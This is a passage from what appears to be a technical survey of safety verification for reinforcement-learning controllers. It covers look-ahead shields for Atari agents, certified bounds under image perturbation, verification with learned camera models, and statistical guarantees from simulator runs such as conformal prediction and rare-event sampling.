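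The bound is too short to catch harm that the agent causes long before it happens. In Bowling, the throw decides whether the ball will miss the pins, hundreds of frames before the ball reaches them. If each action lasts four frames, looking 200 frames ahead takes 50 steps and gives up to 18⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶², paths. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it steps onto a conveyor belt because it can't see that the belt ends in another vat.

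In such cases the agent eventually reaches a state with no safe action, and the shield can only let it continue. A longer search at that point would not help, because the shield needed to intervene earlier, when a safe action still existed.

The shield also needs a copy of the emulator while the agent is playing. The saved state includes the game's hidden timers and random number generator, so the shield can compute when the next enemy will appear, even though this isn't shown on the screen. A factory robot has no such copy of its surroundings, so its shield would have to use a simulator that starts from an estimate of the current state, runs faster than real time and predicts what people nearby will do. Any error in these predictions could make the shield allow an unsafe action.

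### Later searches through games and simulators

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) later used a similar search in *CROP* to find the lowest total reward an agent could receive when an attacker can slightly change its screen images. They ran every trace that such changes could cause in Pong and Freeway.

To do this, they needed a list of the actions that the attacker could force in each state. They added random noise to the image many times and averaged the network's score for each action. These averages can change only gradually when the image changes. If the averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with q₁ for the best action, q₂ for the second best and so on, the attacker cannot force anything outside the k best actions with a change smaller than

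rₖ = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(qₖ₊₁))

Here σ is the strength of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the three best actions have averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, then r₁ is 0.029 and r₂ is 0.042. If the attacker can change the image by at most 0.02, the agent always takes the best action, and the search follows a single branch. If the limit is 0.035, the second-best action is also possible, so the search follows two branches.

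On Freeway, the guaranteed minimum often equalled the reward the agent earned under an actual attack, so no higher guarantee was possible. On Pong, the method gave useful guarantees only for small changes. Larger changes let the attacker force more actions. With two possible actions at every step, 30 steps give about a billion traces.

Wu and colleagues assume a deterministic game, and their guarantee covers reward over a limited number of steps. It applies to an agent that uses the averaged scores, and it holds only with high probability because the averages come from random samples. The same search could check safety if it also applied a labelling function to every state. *COPA* (2022) applies a similar search to attacks on an agent's training data, and warns that a worst-case guarantee for any environment may require exploring every possible state.

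#### Searching for dangerous situations

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba et al., 2022) uses a non-exhaustive search to look for dangerous situations in Super Mario Bros. The program tries actions until Mario dies, then goes back and tries others until it finds a route to the end of the level. The points on this route where it had to turn back are called boundary states, because after a wrong action there, Mario cannot be saved.

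They then placed trained agents in these states and let them play for 40 steps. An agent with a large set of actions died in about 38 per cent of the tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10 per cent. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents took several days on a computer cluster. Across all the agents and tests, the correlation between failures and reward was −0.7, close in strength to the 0.69 that Giacobbe and colleagues found between safety and reward.

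These tests find weaknesses efficiently, but their failure rates do not apply to normal play, because the search chose the route and an agent playing from the beginning of the level may never reach the same states.

The tests can't prove safety either. If the result of an action is random, the search repeats the action to see the different outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 10 per cent, 22 repetitions give a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In a search with 100 such outcomes, the chance of seeing them all would be about 0.003 per cent. To choose the number of repetitions, Tappler and colleagues also need to know the probability of the rarest outcome, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

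#### Look-ahead shields since 2021

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield that also looks a fixed number of steps ahead, using either a learned model or a simulator. The main difference is that after finding a danger, it simulates the following steps and chooses the safe action with the best predicted reward. The bounded-prescience shield instead takes the safe action that the agent ranks highest, and that ranking doesn't account for the danger. The newer method stores the value of each action in a table, so as described it suits small environments better than games with screen images.

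Exhaustive execution has not become a standard way to verify agents. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares many verification tools, none of which runs an emulator through every case. Only three entries in the comparison cover more than one decision, and the survey reports a lack of standard benchmarks for such checks.

Other shields for Atari agents do not need the emulator at run time. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) looks ahead with a learned model instead, which takes less computation but makes the safety guarantee only approximate.

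## Verifying against a model learned from the simulator

A learned model can replace the emulator in a safety proof as well as in a shield. If the model is a neural network or another function that a verifier can bound over whole sets of states, the methods for known equations apply to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the simulator and record many states with the next states or camera images that follow from them.
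2. Train a model to reproduce these records, using only operations that a verifier can handle.
3. Find a number e such that the model's prediction for one step is never wrong by more than e.
4. Compute the reachable sets of the policy and the model together, and enlarge the set by e in every direction at each step.

If the enlarged sets avoid the unsafe states, the policy is safe in the simulator too. The third step is the hardest, because comparing the model with the simulator at finitely many states cannot establish e.

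The error bound e only has to hold on the enlarged sets. If the simulator's state lies in the enlarged set at some step and e is valid throughout that set, the simulator's next state lies in the next enlarged set, and the same argument applies to the step after that. The verifier computes these sets, so engineers can see which states the bound must cover. The training data may contain few of these states, especially if it was collected with a different policy from the one being verified.

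### How small errors grow

Let F be one step of the closed loop in the simulator and G one step with the learned model. Both start from the same state, and after t steps they are at xₜ and yₜ. Suppose that F and G differ by at most e at every state the simulator visits, and that G can stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L. The gap after the next step is then

|F(xₜ) − G(yₜ)| ≤ |F(xₜ) − G(xₜ)| + |G(xₜ) − G(yₜ)| ≤ e + L·|xₜ − yₜ|

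The gap is 0 at the start, at most e after one step, at most e + Le after two, and so on. After T steps it is at most

e(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L = 1, the sum is eT. With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the gap can reach about 11.6 for L = 1.1 and 0.5 for L = 1, but it stays below 0.1 for L = 0.9. A model that is accurate over one step may therefore be useless over fifty steps unless the closed loop brings nearby states closer together.

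The formula can also be much too pessimistic, because L depends on how we measure the difference between states. Suppose a learned model of the braking car is wrong by at most 1 cm in distance and 1 cm/s in speed at each step. The next distance is d − v, so gaps of 1 cm and 1 cm/s can become a 2 cm gap in the next distance, which makes L = 2. After ten seconds, the formula bounds the gap at only about 10 m.

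We get a far better bound by tracking the barrier function B = d − 2v instead of the speed. While the car brakes, B halves every second and the new distance is (d + B)/2. The model's error adds at most 3 cm per step to the gap in B between the car and the model, so that gap never exceeds 6 cm. The gap in distance is at most half its previous value plus 3 cm from the gap in B and 1 cm of new error, so it never exceeds 8 cm. Both bounds hold as long as the car and the model keep braking.

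### A learned camera for a taxiing aircraft

In many systems the equations of motion are available, and only the camera image is hard to describe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centre line and its heading. The controller's network estimates both from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle.

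To bound the steering, a verifier needs a definition of which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway. Katz and colleagues defined this set by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Here, the generator takes as input the aircraft's position and heading and two random numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

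The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network with four inputs instead of 128. Most verifiers require simple ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one to imitate the generator. They then used a finite abstraction of the closed loop to prove that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre line within a few seconds.

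The proof does not include a margin for images that the generator cannot produce. Katz and colleagues measured this gap by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the most similar image that the generator can produce for the same state. These distances cover only recorded images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so they do not bound the error on an unrecorded image. A small difference in pixels could also still cause a large difference in steering.

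### Tighter bounds with the same camera

The reachable sets in this method were also larger than necessary. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two causes in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. First, the method bounds the steering over a whole cell and combines the extreme steering angles with the extreme headings, even if they never occur together. The same mistake made the braking car appear to drive backwards. Second, the method then rounds every result outwards to whole cells, which adds more impossible states at each step.

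To reduce the first error, Cai and colleagues added the equations of motion to the joined network as a final layer, which they call composition, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. To reduce the second, they chained several copies of the resulting network into one larger network and rounded to cells less often. Other tools use the same symbolic unrolling with known equations, but here each step also contains an image generator.

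Composition can fail because the equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The verifier cannot compute a finite bound if its first rough estimate of the angle extends past 90 degrees. Cai and colleagues avoided this by analyzing the network exactly, but their exact analysis works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than the new method's. The new method therefore proves safety in some cases where the earlier one raises a false alarm. It does not make the generator's images any closer to the camera's, and Cai and colleagues point out that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

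### One image for each state

Latent variables in a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to the images a camera would take. If the verifier uses a wide range, it covers many images that never occur, and a narrow range may exclude some that do.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables. A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe, and theirs produces exactly one image for each state. They trained it to match the simulator's images most closely in the pixels that matter most to the controller. To find these pixels, they covered one small patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the controller's action changed. The training objective also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the simulator's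 image and on the generated one.

The second part made a large difference on MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill. Without it, the images were slightly more accurate, but the average error in the action was 0.248 instead of 0.018. The closed loop with generated images differed from the real one by 3.05 per cent of the range of the states, instead of 0.07 per cent. Similarity between generated and real images is therefore weak evidence that the policy will behave the same way on both.

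This suggests a more useful error bound, on the difference between the actions the controller takes on a generated image and on the real one. If that difference never exceeded ε, a verifier could add ε to the range of actions at every step and ignore differences in the pixels. Geng and colleagues measured the average difference but did not bound the largest one. They also compared the two closed loops from 20 starting states per task. The average gap was below 1 per cent of the range of the states on three standard control tasks, but 4.45 per cent for a braking car. They leave a statistical bound on this gap to future work, so their proofs apply only to the learned camera.

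Removing the latent variables made verification easier. With the same verifier and starting sets, the computed reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Even so, 8 per cent of the starting states for CartPole and 56 per cent of those for the braking car were still undecided after 800 seconds. On average, the generated image and the controller together caused about 67 to 78 per cent of the overestimate. In the tests of CLIPPER, whose controllers receive the state directly, most of the error that mattered came from the equations of motion.

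### Latent variables with a physical meaning

A deterministic model suits CartPole, where the state determines the image. On a road, changes in light alter the image even when the car is in the same place, and a proof that considers only one image per state ignores this variation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latent variables but gave them a physical meaning. In their colour model of a road, the only latent variable is the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees.

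The car's state determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's height rescales and shifts their brightness and colour. A proof with this model covers any height of the sun, but not rain, because no input of the model represents rain. The verifier lets the sun's height change freely at every step, so the bounds also cover impossible sequences, such as the sun jumping from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. Including these sequences only makes the bounds looser.

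The training images came from 240 runs of the controller in the driving simulator CARLA, so they show situations that the controller creates. In those runs, the controller received the true distance to the obstacle. When it estimates the distance from images instead, it may brake differently and reach states that the runs did not include.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, on which the earlier method could not prove a single state safe. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the brakes 20 times per second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, and the verifier must decide for each cell whether the car always stops in time.

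| Learned camera | Verification | GPU-hours | Proven safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

In 2025 the best result left 38 per cent of the state space unresolved. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of it with the same GAN, and over 80 per cent of the colour version with their world model.

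The resolved cells include every cell in which the search found at least one start that leads to a collision, and these make up more than a third of the grid. No policy could prevent most of these collisions. At full power the brakes slow the car by 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. By the same calculation, a collision is unavoidable from about 32 per cent of the starting region. The verification therefore shows that the policy stops in time from nearly every start where stopping is possible, as long as the GAN provides the images.

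Akinwande and colleagues first sampled thousands of runs per cell to find collisions. They then computed forward reachable sets and, where these were too loose, combined them with backward analysis, as FaBRIC does. The backward analysis decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, while symbolic unrolling decided only three more. They used about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours on cells that Cai and colleagues had not resolved.

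The result for the colour version is not a like-for-like comparison because Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance estimator, which uses attention (the operation at the core of transformers), with a simpler convolutional network. In a separate test with a budget of 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network estimated distances less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 m, against 0.17 m for the attention network. Almost all of the unresolved cells were still waiting for analysis, which Akinwande and colleagues expect to bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

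The usefulness of the completed grey benchmark depends on how well the GAN reproduces the simulator's images. The GAN scored 0.449 on new simulator images on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, while a world model with a fourteenth as many parameters scored 0.713. The GAN reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses much of its structure. The comparison may somewhat understate the GAN's accuracy, because its training images are unpublished and may have looked different from the new ones. The proof covered only values from −0.01 to 0.01 for each of the GAN's four latent variables, and it is unclear how much real variation this represents.

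Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects either model to the camera it replaces. They also do not claim that their results are sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

### Bounds from the geometry of the scene

For simple scenes, a verifier can bound the image without a learned camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects and describes how each one moves as the state changes. In CartPole, for example, the cart slides sideways, and the pole moves with it and rotates.

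Their method works as follows:

1. For a given range of states, compute how far each object can move or turn.
2. For each pixel, find two linear functions of the movement that bound the object's brightness from below and above. Do the same for its mask, which is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere.
3. Combine the objects from back to front. If an object has brightness b and mask m, the new pixel value is m·b + (1 − m)·(value behind it).
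4. Pass the bounds on the pixels through the policy and the equations of motion to bound the next state.

These bounds contain every image that the scene description allows, which a learned camera model does not guarantee. There is therefore no model error to estimate, as long as the simulator draws the scene exactly as described. However, the method needs the equations of motion and a scene with a few separate objects.

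Estornell and colleagues tested it on CartPole, a pendulum, and Acrobot (a chain of two swinging arms), using colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the largest images took 4 seconds per step for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm, whose position depends on both angles.

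An Atari screen also consists mostly of a few moving objects, so part of this approach might carry over. But the equations describing how these objects move would still be missing.

### Learning the dynamics with an error bound

If the equations of motion are also missing, the model has to predict the next state too. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) bounds the error of such a model and uses the bound to build a finite abstraction.

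They predict the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a best estimate and a standard deviation σ(x) at each state x. The deviation is small near recorded transitions and grows away from them. For data without noise, the error of the estimate is at most

σ(x)·√(B² − d)

B limits how sharply the true function can vary, and d is calculated from the data, though the user may set it to 0 to be safe. With B = 10 and σ = 0.01, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.1. If the policy goes somewhere with little data, σ increases and the bound widens. An average error measured on test data would not show that predictions are less certain there.

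The bound is only as reliable as B. Reed and colleagues explain how to calculate B from a limit on how fast the dynamics can change between nearby states. Users can get that limit from knowledge of the system or estimate it from samples, but the earlier argument about finitely many queries applies to any such estimate. Reed and colleagues also assume that the training data are sufficient for an accurate model and that the user knows which states the system can reach in one step from the region under analysis.

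#### Fewer dimensions

To keep the number of cells small, Reed and colleagues first compress the state with an encoder, a network that maps it to a few latent coordinates. Compression can merge states that behave differently. For example, if we recorded the braking car's distance but not its speed, the same distance could be followed by many different next distances. The learned model therefore predicts a set of possible next points instead of one.

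The encoder must also compress the regions to reach or avoid. Reed and colleagues make this easier by restricting the encoder to convex functions. They map many sample points from each region, draw a convex shape around the results and enlarge it so that it very probably contains the whole compressed region. The finite abstraction has a move from one cell to another whenever the model's prediction, enlarged by its error bound, allows it. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, the original system also reaches the goal safely from every corresponding state, with a confidence of at least 99.99 per cent in the experiments.

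In the largest experiment, a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning steers a robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings and the direction to its goal. Reed and colleagues compressed the 26 variables to two and proved that the robot reaches its goal safely from about 48 per cent of the compressed space. Building the abstraction took about 1.7 hours.

The problem was well suited to this large reduction because the robot moves in two dimensions and the obstacles are fixed, so the robot's position determines all 24 readings. A system with 26 independent variables would lose much more information if reduced to two dimensions. The memory of an Atari game would also violate the smoothness assumption.

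### A finite model with a probabilistic error bound

Researchers can also train a finite model directly. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) learns a finite model of the environment and a simpler version of the policy that acts on the model's abstract states. The model is trained to reconstruct the next real state, predict the reward and reproduce the policy's action from these abstract states. The training objective also penalises any difference between the next abstract states the model predicts and those the encoder assigns to the real next state. A model checker can then compute exact probabilities for the finite model.

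We can transfer these probabilities to the simulator by bounding the model's average error, without bounding its largest error. The error at a state is the most by which the model can misjudge the probability that the next state belongs to some group of abstract states. For each step, we average this error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. If no abstract state mixes safe and unsafe states, the probability of failure within T steps differs between the model and the simulator by at most the sum of these averages. For example, if the average error is 0.001 at every step, the difference after 100 steps is at most 0.1, so if the model checker computes a failure probability of 2 per cent, the simulator's is at most 12 per cent.

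Engineers can run the policy to estimate the model's average error over the states the policy actually visits. If they retrain the policy, they have to measure the error again. The bound can't prove that a failure never happens, because a model with a small average error can still be completely wrong about a rare state.

The errors add up with every step, so long runs require very accurate models. To bound the difference by 1 percentage point over 1,000 steps, the average error must be at most 0.00001. The bound must also include the sampling error in the estimate of that average.

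### Shielding Atari agents with a learned model

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* applies a learned model to the games that Giacobbe and Kroening studied. The shield uses DreamerV2, a reinforcement learning system that trains its agent mostly on experience simulated by its world model. The world model compresses each screen image into a latent state and predicts future latent states, images and rewards.

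For the shield, the model also learns to predict safety violations. Two further networks, called safety critics, estimate the violations that will follow after an imagined run ends. A separate backup policy learns only to avoid violations and ignores the score. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 runs of 15 steps in the world model, using the agent's normal policy.
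2. It adds the critics' estimates, which extend the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
3. If at least 99 per cent of the runs appear safe, the normal policy chooses the action. Otherwise, the backup policy does.

The learned shield looks further ahead than the bounded-prescience shield and predicts without the emulator, so it can run throughout training. Someone must still label the real states as safe or unsafe during training.

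The paper proves a bound on the sampling error. To estimate the share of safe runs to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the shield needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.1, this is 185 runs, so 512 are more than enough. But the proof assumes that the runs come from the true dynamics, and the shield takes them from the learned model. Even a million imagined runs would not correct a model that fails to predict a laser. The paper leaves a bound on the model's error to future work.

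That error could easily matter more than the sampling error. If the model misjudged the next state by 1 per cent on average, the predicted probability of a violation could be wrong by 15 percentage points after 15 steps, which is more than the 10 per cent limit the shield is supposed to enforce. The critics' estimates for the remaining steps have no error bound either, and the backup policy may itself cause a violation.

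The experiments covered two games. In Assault, the agent must avoid lasers and keep its gun from overheating. In Seaquest, it controls a submarine and must avoid being hit, manage its oxygen and surface only under certain conditions.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
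| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations during training by 27 per cent in Assault and 69 per cent in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell in Seaquest. Each result comes from a single training run of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Thousands of violations remained in both games. Many may have occurred early in training, when the world model and the backup policy had little data to learn from. A learned shield of this kind can reduce accidents during training, but it cannot rule them out.

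## Statistical guarantees from simulator runs

Engineers can also run the policy at random in the simulator itself and use the results to calculate a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. This requires neither equations nor a learned model, so there is no model error to account for. However, no finite number of runs can prove that a policy never fails from a continuous set of starts.

### Runs without a failure

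The calculation for 300 safe runs also works for other numbers. If a policy fails in a random run with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and it is even smaller for a policy that fails more often. After n runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − c that the failure probability is below p, provided that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c, or equivalently n ≥ ln c / ln(1 − p)

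For p = 0.001 and c = 0.01, this is 4.60517/0.0010005, or 4,603 runs after rounding up.

| Claim about the failure probability | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| below 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 99 per cent confidence describes the reliability of the test. If a policy fails in at least 1 in 1,000 runs, at most 1 in 100 such tests would end without a failure. This does not mean that a particular policy that passes has a 99 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how common good policies are.

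Raising the confidence level from 99 to 99.99 per cent only doubles the number of runs needed, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. At 1.66 million steps per second, the speed of Karten and colleagues' version of HalfCheetah, 4.6 billion runs of 1,000 steps would take about 32 days. The same number of one-minute tests on a single real robot would take about 8,800 years.

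The number of runs needed does not depend on network size or the number of state variables. The policy can be a transformer with camera input and a long memory, as long as it can run in the simulator.

If one run fails, the engineer can still claim "below 1 in 1,000" with 99 per cent confidence, but only if the test has about 6,640 runs in total and the engineer chose that number in advance. Testing until 4,603 runs in a row succeed does not support the claim, because even a policy that fails in 1 run out of 500 would eventually produce such a streak.

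### How the assumptions fail

The formula requires independent runs. Suppose an engineer has 100 copies of the simulator complete 47 runs each but forgets to give them different random seeds. The log contains 4,700 successful runs, but they are the same 47 runs repeated 100 times, so they support only an upper bound of about 9 per cent on the failure probability. Cutting one long drive into 4,603 pieces does not produce independent runs either, because the pieces share the same road and weather.

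The test scenarios must also come from the distribution that the policy will meet in use. Suppose it snows in 1 test run out of 10,000 but in 1 real trip out of 10, and the policy fails in 5 per cent of snowy runs and never otherwise. It fails in 1 test run out of 200,000, so it has a 98 per cent chance of passing the 4,603-run test. In use, it fails on 1 trip out of 200. If engineers know that no scenario is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, they can multiply the test bound by k to get a bound on the failure rate in use. Here k is 1,000, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes a bound of 1, which excludes no failure rate.

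The policy must be fixed before the test. If an engineer tests 100 policies that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one completes 4,603 runs without a failure. To keep 99 per cent confidence when choosing among 100 policies, each one needs 9,206 runs. Retraining a policy on its failures and repeating the same scenarios also invalidates the guarantee, because the policy may have learned only those scenarios, so the new version needs new random runs.

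### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking extends this kind of test to any property that a program can check on a finished run. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes it as an alternative to ordinary model checking that avoids state explosion. In Gros and colleagues' version for deep policies, the network chooses the actions while a tool simulates a Markov decision process. The tool never has to store all the reachable states. It does need an executable formal model, although the statistics would work with any simulator that produces independent runs.

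The result gives a probability over whole runs, including the random start, the environment's random events and any random choices by the policy. Every run has to end, so the result covers only a limited time.

*SOCRATES* (2020), a platform for analysing neural networks, uses a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough. The user chooses a target probability θ, a margin δ and two error rates. The test then indicates whether the property holds with probability at least θ + δ or at most θ − δ. If the true probability lies between these values, either answer is acceptable.

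For θ = 0.999, δ = 0.0005 and error rates of 1 per cent, the test starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each sample:

- a success multiplies the ratio by 0.9985/0.9995, which is about 0.999
- a failure multiplies it by 0.0015/0.0005 = 3
- if the ratio falls to 1/99, the test accepts the higher probability
- if the ratio rises to 99, the test accepts the lower one

If there are no failures, the test ends after 4,591 samples. Each failure adds about 1,100 more, and five failures in quick succession end the test with a negative verdict. In *SOCRATES* each sample is a random input to the network, so the probability applies to single decisions. Using whole runs as samples instead gives a result about the closed loop.

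A policy can make almost every decision correctly and still fail often. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. A network may choose the same action as an expert in every state but one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is nearly perfect, but if most routes pass through that state, most runs fail.

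The paper therefore recommends comparing average rewards over simulated runs, and plots the estimate for 1 to 100 runs of the optimal policy. If the reward is always between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 100 runs within 0.14 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the distribution of rewards. This is accurate enough to detect a policy that often falls into a hole, but not to certify that falls are rare.

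### Reachable sets from sampled runs

Estimating a reachable set from sampled runs is more flexible than only counting failures, which requires engineers to define a failure first. They can compare the estimated set with any unsafe set afterwards.

Conformal prediction is one way to compute such a set. It uses separate data to measure how wrong a model's predictions are. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, apply it as follows:

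1. Fit a linear model of the system to some training runs.
2. For each of a separate group of calibration runs, compare every state with the model's prediction. Record the largest error in the run, measured in standard deviations, as the run's score.
3. Choose one of the highest scores as a threshold.
4. Propagate the starting set and all permitted actions through the model, and enlarge the resulting sets by the threshold.

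With 59 calibration runs, the threshold is the highest score. Let q be the score that 5 per cent of all runs exceed. The chance that none of the 59 runs exceeds q is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the computed sets therefore contain at least 95 per cent of future runs at every step. This is the zero-failure bound with a failure defined as a run that leaves the sets.

The number of runs does not depend on the horizon because each run has only one score. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that separate bounds for each step are not enough, because errors at different steps can be correlated. Engineers could add up the failure probabilities of all the steps, but keeping the total to 5 per cent over 1,000 steps would allow only 0.005 per cent for each step, which would require about 60,000 runs instead of 59.

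Conformal methods often give a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over all calibration sets. With 100 runs, the usual rule for 95 per cent coverage selects the 96th-smallest score. Huang and colleagues calculate that the actual coverage is below 95 per cent for 43.6 per cent of calibration sets. Because an engineer has just one calibration set, Huang and colleagues use a stricter rule, which selects the 99th-smallest score in this case.

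The probability applies to future runs with the same policy and distribution of starting states as the calibration runs. If engineers collected the data with an earlier policy, the new one may drive the system into states that the data rarely covers. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating the model's error instead of the state. If the model is accurate, its errors hardly change when a new policy changes the states. They tested this on a linear system with five state variables and a nonlinear one with two. After they changed the starting states and the controller, average coverage stayed above 99 per cent, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

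#### The scenario approach

The scenario approach fits the smallest set of a chosen shape around all the sampled states. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses both this approach and conformal prediction to verify reachable sets represented by neural networks.

For the braking car, we could record the distance and speed after five seconds in n random runs and draw the smallest box around the results. Four numbers define the box. At most four runs determine its sides, and without the others it would be the same, so those others act almost like independent tests. For a set defined by d numbers in a convex optimisation problem, the chance that more than a share ε of future runs ends outside is at most

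Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

For the car, 153 runs give 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of future runs end inside the box. With six state variables, the box has 12 sides, and the same guarantee requires about 360 runs. The guarantee again applies to future runs whose starting states come from the same distribution as the sample.

#### Missing a small region

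A set that contains 95 per cent of future runs may still differ in shape from the set of reachable states. If one start in 1,000 sends the car off the road, a set can leave out all of those runs and still meet the 95 per cent requirement. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) therefore study a stricter goal in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, where every reachable state must lie within a distance r of the estimated set and every point of the estimated set must lie within r of a reachable state.

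They prove that this goal can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with both the number of variables n and the time horizon T. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and L a limit on how quickly the system's rate of change varies between states. For some systems, any method based on independent random samples has a chance greater than δ of missing the goal if it uses fewer than

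½·(e^(LT)·R/(2r))ⁿ·ln(1/(2δ))

samples. With L = T = 1, r = R/10 and δ = 0.01, this is about 360 samples for two variables and 12 million for six. Doubling the time horizon raises the second number to 5 billion. The theorem does not cover methods that choose each start based on earlier results. In the experiments, such a method used its samples more efficiently, but the number it needed still grew in the same way with the number of variables.

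Conformal and scenario methods need so few runs because they allow the estimate to miss improbable regions, however far away those regions are.

### Estimating rare failures

Plain simulation is also inefficient for estimating a small failure probability, because almost every run is a success. Two other methods improve on it, as the example of the robot near the cliff shows. The robot steps towards the edge with probability 1/3 and otherwise steps away. If it starts 10 m from the edge, its chance of falling is 1 in 1,024, and plain simulation needs about 102,000 runs to estimate that chance with a relative standard error of 10 per cent.

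Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose we simulate a robot that moves towards the edge with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Every run now ends in a fall. We weight each fall by its probability under the real rules divided by its probability under the changed rules. If the robot starts 10 m from the edge, every fall has ten more steps towards the edge than away from it. Each of these ten extra steps contributes a factor of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the factors for the other steps cancel in pairs. The weight is therefore always (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so a single run gives the exact probability of a fall under the real rules.

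Real problems rarely have such a perfect change, and a poor one can be misleading. If engineers make wet roads more common, they may see few failures caused by low sun. Each of those failures has a large weight, so a sample without any of them gives too low an estimate. The engineers must also control the simulator's random events and know their probabilities, which a closed program may not allow.

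Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the probabilities. From 10 m, the robot reaches 5 m with probability 1/32, and from there it reaches the edge with probability 1/32. We can simulate 10,000 robots from 10 m, save the states of those that reach 5 m, and start another 10,000 from the saved states. Multiplying the fractions that complete each stage estimates the failure probability as accurately as 165,000 plain runs would. From 30 m, where the probability of failure is about one in a billion, six stages of 10,000 runs are as accurate as 58 billion plain runs.

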